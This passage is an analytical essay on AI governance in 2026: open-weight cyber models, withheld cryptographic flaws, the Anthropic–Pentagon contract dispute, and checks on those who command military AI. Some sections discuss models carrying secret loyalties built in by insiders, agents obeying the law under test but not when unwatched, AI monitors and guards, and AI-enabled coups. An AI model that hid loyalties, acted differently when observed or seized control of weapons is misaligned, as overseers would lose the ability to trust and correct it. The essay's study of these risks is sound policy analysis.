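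Anthropic expected the defenders' advantage to be temporary. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, and gave it to trusted partners before anyone could download it. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that it had strong abilities, comparable to Mythos Preview's, about five months after Glasswing began. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). The US standards agency NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American systems. Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

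By any of these estimates, attackers could download a strong model long before maintainers had caught up. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in early September the ledger marked only 202 flaws as fixed. The partners had made far more repairs in their own products, so the head start helped the public mainly through those repairs.

Open release has not clearly caused a disaster. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued the case for banning open models had weakened because nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This is limited evidence, because investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

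Open release also helps defenders outside the trusted few. In November the security firm Echo had three models search the same open-source code. Its searches with GLM-5.3 cost about $22, compared with $303 for Mythos 5.1, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*. Only one of the 121 possible flaws turned up with all three models. Echo ran each model once, so chance explains some of the difference in findings, but a defender who relies on one company's model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another.

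In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-assisted attacks and that hospitals and water treatment plants were among those at risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Intelligence agencies also warned that such attacks could be months, not years, away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. But by November VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and WannaCry relied on a flaw that Microsoft had already repaired. If most attacks still rely on flaws with existing repairs, many hospitals and towns would gain more from someone who installs updates and checks passwords than from early access to Mythos. That could change if attackers begin to use large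 numbers of unrepaired flaws.

### A weakness that nobody can patch

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages, payments and passwords secret. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both had planned to move their systems to those standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

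The case for secrecy is stronger for a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm than for an ordinary software flaw. The fault lies in the mathematics, so no maintainer can repair it, and every bank, browser and government office that uses the algorithm has to replace it. Publishing the method would let attackers use it until the replacement is finished. Anthropic did publish an attack in July on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, because the attack did not affect any system in use (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old ones.

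Secrecy still leaves insiders safer than everyone else. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government know which algorithms are weak and can replace those first, while a regional hospital has to guess which ones to replace or replace them all. Anyone who records encrypted messages today may be able to read them later, so each month of delay may expose more messages even if no attack happens now. Outsiders also have to trust the companies' claim that there is no immediate threat, which they cannot check without the details. Neither company has set a date for publishing them.

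The government they told first also has mixed interests, because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks other people's codes. In the 1970s IBM designed a national encryption standard to resist a kind of attack that the NSA asked it to keep secret. Outsiders did not rediscover the attack until around 1990, so in that case secrecy protected the public. The Windows flaw behind WannaCry shows that secrecy can also put the public at risk. On 2 December the NSA urged everyone to switch at once, which suggests that this time it put defence first.

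### Control versus distribution

In July 2026, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, described the choice as "control vs. distribution". In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he explains that fear of misuse leads people to restrict the best models to governments or trusted parties, while fear of concentrated power leads people to spread them widely. Barak rejects both extremes and wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks.

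He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in software security. Companies now neglect security partly because programmers' time is expensive and new features sell, but cheap AI programming would let them improve security and still add features. AI could also act as a round-the-clock security team for a hospital or city hall that cannot afford one, installing updates and watching for intruders. He therefore thinks helping defenders matters at least as much as blocking attackers, though attackers may adopt the tools sooner. Glasswing's figures support his optimism about finding flaws, but volunteers and hospitals may remain short of time until AI can also do the checking and updating reliably.

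Barak also argues that a company which trusts its AI with national security, or with building the next model, should be able to make it safe enough for the public, where many people would notice its failures. Monitoring helps too, because the risk of detection gives spies more reason to stay away than the risk that the model will refuse. But a company can monitor only the models it runs, not copies that people have downloaded. Monitoring also requires reading what customers type, and Barak would limit this by letting only AI monitors with strict rules read the data.

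The best case for tight control of cyber abilities is that defenders need time and open release cannot be undone. Fasano and colleagues argue that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they acknowledge that the model could also help defenders. Five months may be too short to repair most of the world's software, but it let large companies find and start fixing flaws that attackers could otherwise have found first.

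### Why biology is different

Restriction makes more sense for biology, partly because the harm is much harder to repair. Companies can write and send out a software patch within days. The first authorised Covid-19 vaccine took a record 11 months or so from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, and producing enough for the world took much longer. Restriction also deprives the public of less. Almost everyone relies on software that needs repairing, but few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and a company could vet those who do. Poorly funded laboratories in countries that face many outbreaks might struggle to pass that vetting, as small clinics do with Mythos.

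In a 2025 test of practical virology questions, experts averaged about 22% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. Answering questions is much easier than working safely with a virus, and Barak notes that attackers also need materials, equipment and a way to avoid detection. But he suspects that a lack of information is a bigger obstacle to biological attacks than to chemical or nuclear ones, and he is less sure that defenders have the advantage in biology than in software.

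Governments have successfully restricted access to a dangerous pathogen before. After smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham in 1978 and killed a woman, countries destroyed their samples or handed them over, and since the 1980s only two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, have officially held the virus. But an AI model is harder to lock up than a virus sample because it is a file that can be copied.

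Barak expects open models to make this knowledge available eventually, so he sees refusals by company models as a way to "buy time" for early detection, faster vaccines, better protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. If open-weight models catch up as quickly in biology as they did in hacking, the delay would be four to seven months, which is too short to build those defences. Tight restriction would therefore protect the public long enough only if open-weight developers, including those in China, also kept the dangerous abilities out of the models they publish.

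## What can keep the few who hold force and computing power answerable?

Anthropic decided for itself who would get Mythos first. Societies have long had methods of restraining people with that much discretion over soldiers, and some of those methods might also restrain people who command AI.

### Money and divided command

Since 1689 English law has forbidden the Crown to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and the US Constitution lets Congress fund the army for at most two years at a time. A ruler who loses the legislature's support should therefore run out of money to pay his troops, unless he can raise it without the legislature's approval. In 1862 Prussia's parliament refused to pay for the king's army reforms, and his chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, collected taxes and spent them without an approved budget for four years. After the army beat Austria in 1866, parliament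 retroactively approved the spending.

Robots would weaken a legislature's power to restrain an army by withholding money, because they need no wages. Suppose 100,000 soldiers cost $10 billion a year, and the same number of robots, once bought, cost $500 million a year to power and repair. A president who defied the legislature would have to find only a twentieth as much money. Legislators could regain some leverage by controlling something the robots need constantly, such as the expiring chip licences that O'Gara and colleagues describe. But if a vote to renew the licences failed during a war, the robots might stop working while they were still needed to fight.

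If command is divided, nobody can order enough troops to take over. Rival units that all report to the ruler mainly protect the ruler. American state governors, by contrast, command their own National Guard units unless the president calls those units into federal service. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used his Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent army troops to escort the students in. His power to override the governor protected the public that time, but a president could use the same power to take the Guard from a governor who was resisting a coup.

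Forethought proposes a similar rule for military AI, under which no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. It is hard to know how much is enough, since some coups have needed only a few battalions.

### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several independent companies, so that a secret loyalty built in by one company cannot affect the whole army. Nobody has tried this as a defence against coups, so the case for it rests on reasoning. Suppose three suppliers each provide a third of the army's robots, and each has an independent 10% chance of having built in a secret loyalty.

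| | One supplier | Three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody secretly controls at least a third of the robots | 10% | 27% |
| Chance that most of the robots have a secret loyalty | 10% | 2.8% |

Buying military robots from three suppliers makes a takeover by most of the army much less likely, but increases the chance that some of the robots are disloyal. The protection therefore depends on the loyal robots fighting back. If their designers have told them to stay out of political disputes, a disloyal third of the army may be enough to take over. Using several suppliers also does not protect against a president who openly commands all the robots.

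### Looking for hidden loyalties

Auditors have found a hidden goal in a model when they could study its parameters and training data. Forethought recommends that auditors also examine the training code, and that companies adopt security rules that apply even to senior executives, who are best placed to insert a secret loyalty.

In 1984 the programmer Ken Thompson showed why reading code may not be enough to detect tampering. He described a compiler, a program that turns written code into a form computers can run, that secretly added a master password to a login program. The compiler also copied this hidden behaviour into each new version of itself. Anyone who read the written code of either program would have found nothing wrong. The chief executive in Forethought's scenario, whose AI passes its loyalty to the next generation, would be using much the same method.

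David Wheeler, another computer scientist, later developed a defence. He used a second, unrelated compiler to rebuild the suspect one from its source code and checked whether the results matched exactly. This test does not transfer directly to AI, because developers usually cannot repeat a large training run and get an identical model. But auditors can still use an unrelated developer's tools, since an auditing model from the same company might share the loyalty it is supposed to find. They would also have to check every update, because an update can make a clean model disloyal.

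### Machines that obey the law

Designers could also build AI to refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents, defined as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. These agents would have legal duties without a person's legal rights, and would put obeying the law ahead of obeying the user. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should verify that agents obey the law before giving them any official power.

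Soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, but they often fail to do so. At My Lai in 1968, American troops killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. A few soldiers refused to take part, and a helicopter crew landed to rescue some of the victims. A machine that reliably refused illegal orders would have protected the villagers better than most of the men there did.

Making AI agents reliably obey the law is hard. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists punishments for agents that break the law, such as disabling them, confiscating their assets or destroying them, but finds such punishments very difficult to design. It therefore also considers agents that accept the law as a reason to act, which would obey even when nobody could punish them. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can make such obedience last, because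 an agent might obey the law during tests and break it when people stop watching.

Even an agent that always obeyed the law would protect people only as well as the law does. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. The government had already arrested or driven out the Communist members, and stormtroopers stood in the hall during the vote. A law-following agent would have had to decide whether the vote was valid, and if it accepted the vote, it would have served the dictatorship. O'Keefe and colleagues call their article a first step that leaves many important questions open.

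### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute that began in 2025 showed how much can depend on gaps in the law. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the terms that applied to the Pentagon barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, officials can lawfully buy location records from data brokers, and AI could combine millions of them to show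 where everyone goes. An AI agent whose only limit was the law might help them do this.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work.

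Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She found that the government's entire written justification was a four-page memo. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully understand. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but not that it could impose such broad penalties.

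On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, and noted that the company had advocated limits on AI for years without retaliation, according to a long extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The two laws also define a supply-chain risk differently, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The law at issue before Judge Lin requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary, while the other covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive.

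On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, and Judge Lin's ruling against the wider bans stands.

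Hegseth feared that a private firm would hold "veto power" over the armed forces, but the evidence that Anthropic had such a veto is weak. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a commander needs to know that a weapon will work. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the appeals court cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users and worried that a defence system might "fail to engage". But Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, and it could neither see nor stop the Pentagon's use of Claude. One refusal the government relied on, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The company also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

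Anthropic's supporters feared that the government was removing a private check on its own power. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, wrote that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. That could deter other firms from refusing, including those with better reasons than Anthropic's. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

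A company's refusal to sell to an army is a veto only if the army has no other supplier. An army that can buy from several companies does not need to punish one that refuses, as Hegseth implied when he told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors", but this also means that one company's refusal does very little to protect the public. Neither court decided whether the government should use AI to watch its citizens or to kill without human supervision. Congress could settle both questions by law, and its limits would bind every supplier and have more democratic authority than a company's terms of service.

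### Strong AI for judges, legislators and reporters

Congress and the courts can restrain a government only if they can keep up with it. Boaz Barak, writing in Windows on Theory, observes that they have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive. He wants every oversight body, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong models. Officials sometimes hide wrongdoing by handing over more documents than people have time to read, but AI can read them all.

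However, AI cannot read documents that the government withholds. Judge Lin learned how weak the Pentagon's case was because the lawsuit forced officials to hand over their records. Powerful AI would therefore help overseers most where they already have the legal power to demand information, but a legislature whose majority supports the president may choose not to use that power.

Overseers also need a supply of AI that the executive cannot cut off. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, the executive agency that buys goods and services for the US government, to provide Claude to all three branches. If legislators and judges got their AI only through that agency's contracts, a president could cut off their access along with that of the executive departments. Separate budgets and contracts for Congress and the courts would remove that weakness at little cost.

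### Should AI itself stand guard?

All these safeguards depend on people using them in time. *AI 2040*, the scenario also called Plan A, includes a safeguard that AI could carry out by itself. Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that AI has the values people intended, governments would hand it what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents and party leaders would still run everyday policy, but AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

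Barak thinks relying on an AI's good character in this way is "doomed to fail". He would not want an "AI Snowden" that leaked secrets whenever it disapproved of them, even though he believes Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance helped civil liberties. An AI on a classified network also sees little beyond its task, whereas a human official can go home, read the news and realise that an odd instruction was part of a plot. And armies want predictable machines, so they will push for versions that refuse less, as the Pentagon did.

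He argues that the same limitations make AI a good monitor. Because it follows fixed rules and its operators can erase its memory afterwards, they could let it see more secrets than they would show a human inspector.

| Role of the AI | What it does | How the public could still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient tool | Closes parliament | Nothing stops the president except other people |
| Law-follower | Refuses if the order is illegal | The president finds a legal pretext or changes the law first |
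| Monitor, as Barak proposes | Reports the order to overseers | The overseers support the president or act too late |
| Guard, as in Plan A | Refuses, and keeps control of the weapons | It misjudges the situation and nobody can overrule it |

Monitoring is easier to correct than guarding, because people make the final decision. But it can be too slow, since robots could occupy a parliament before a committee had read the report. If the AI also refused a few clearly defined orders, such as arresting legislators or cancelling an election, people would have more time to respond, and the AI would not need to make broad moral judgements. Barak's objection to AI heroism applies much less to a machine that only refuses and reports, provided that elected legislators wrote the list of orders to refuse.

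Plan A's guard would be stronger than any of these, but its strength is also its main danger. An AI that can stop any coup by controlling the weapons can also stage one, so the guardianship dilemma applies to it fully. Its makers would have to get its values right, with no later chance to correct them. They would also have to agree on what counts as a coup. Astral Codex Ten says countries would probably either give their AIs their own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, so a guard built by an authoritarian government might treat a democratic uprising as a coup.

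### An argument among company leaders

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about how much people should let AI decide. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a debate over whether humans should step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Mills's sources said the idea of ceding some decisions to superintelligent systems was common inside Anthropic.

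Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, had written three days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", without naming Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who also did not name Anthropic, had said that curing cancer in exchange for giving up "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch".

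Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people have claimed for thousands of years that autocrats decide faster and better, but that a society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating that AI should be "just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him.

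His critics could point to his own earlier remarks, some of which The Straits Times quotes. In February 2026 he told the *New York Times* that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, and in late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders". These were predictions, not necessarily what he wanted, and he now separates AI that governs people from AI that does a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Castro (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds the two increasingly hard to separate.

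Plan A's guard falls between Amodei's two categories. Refusing to launch a missile is a narrow job, but an AI that refuses a president's order overrules an elected leader. Democracies already let unelected judges overrule elected leaders, because a constitution gives judges that power and a large enough majority can change the constitution. A legislature could give an AI a limited veto on the same terms and require, say, a two-thirds vote to alter it or switch it off. The veto would then have a democratic basis, but it would work only if the legislators, not the president or the company that built the AI, controlled those changes.
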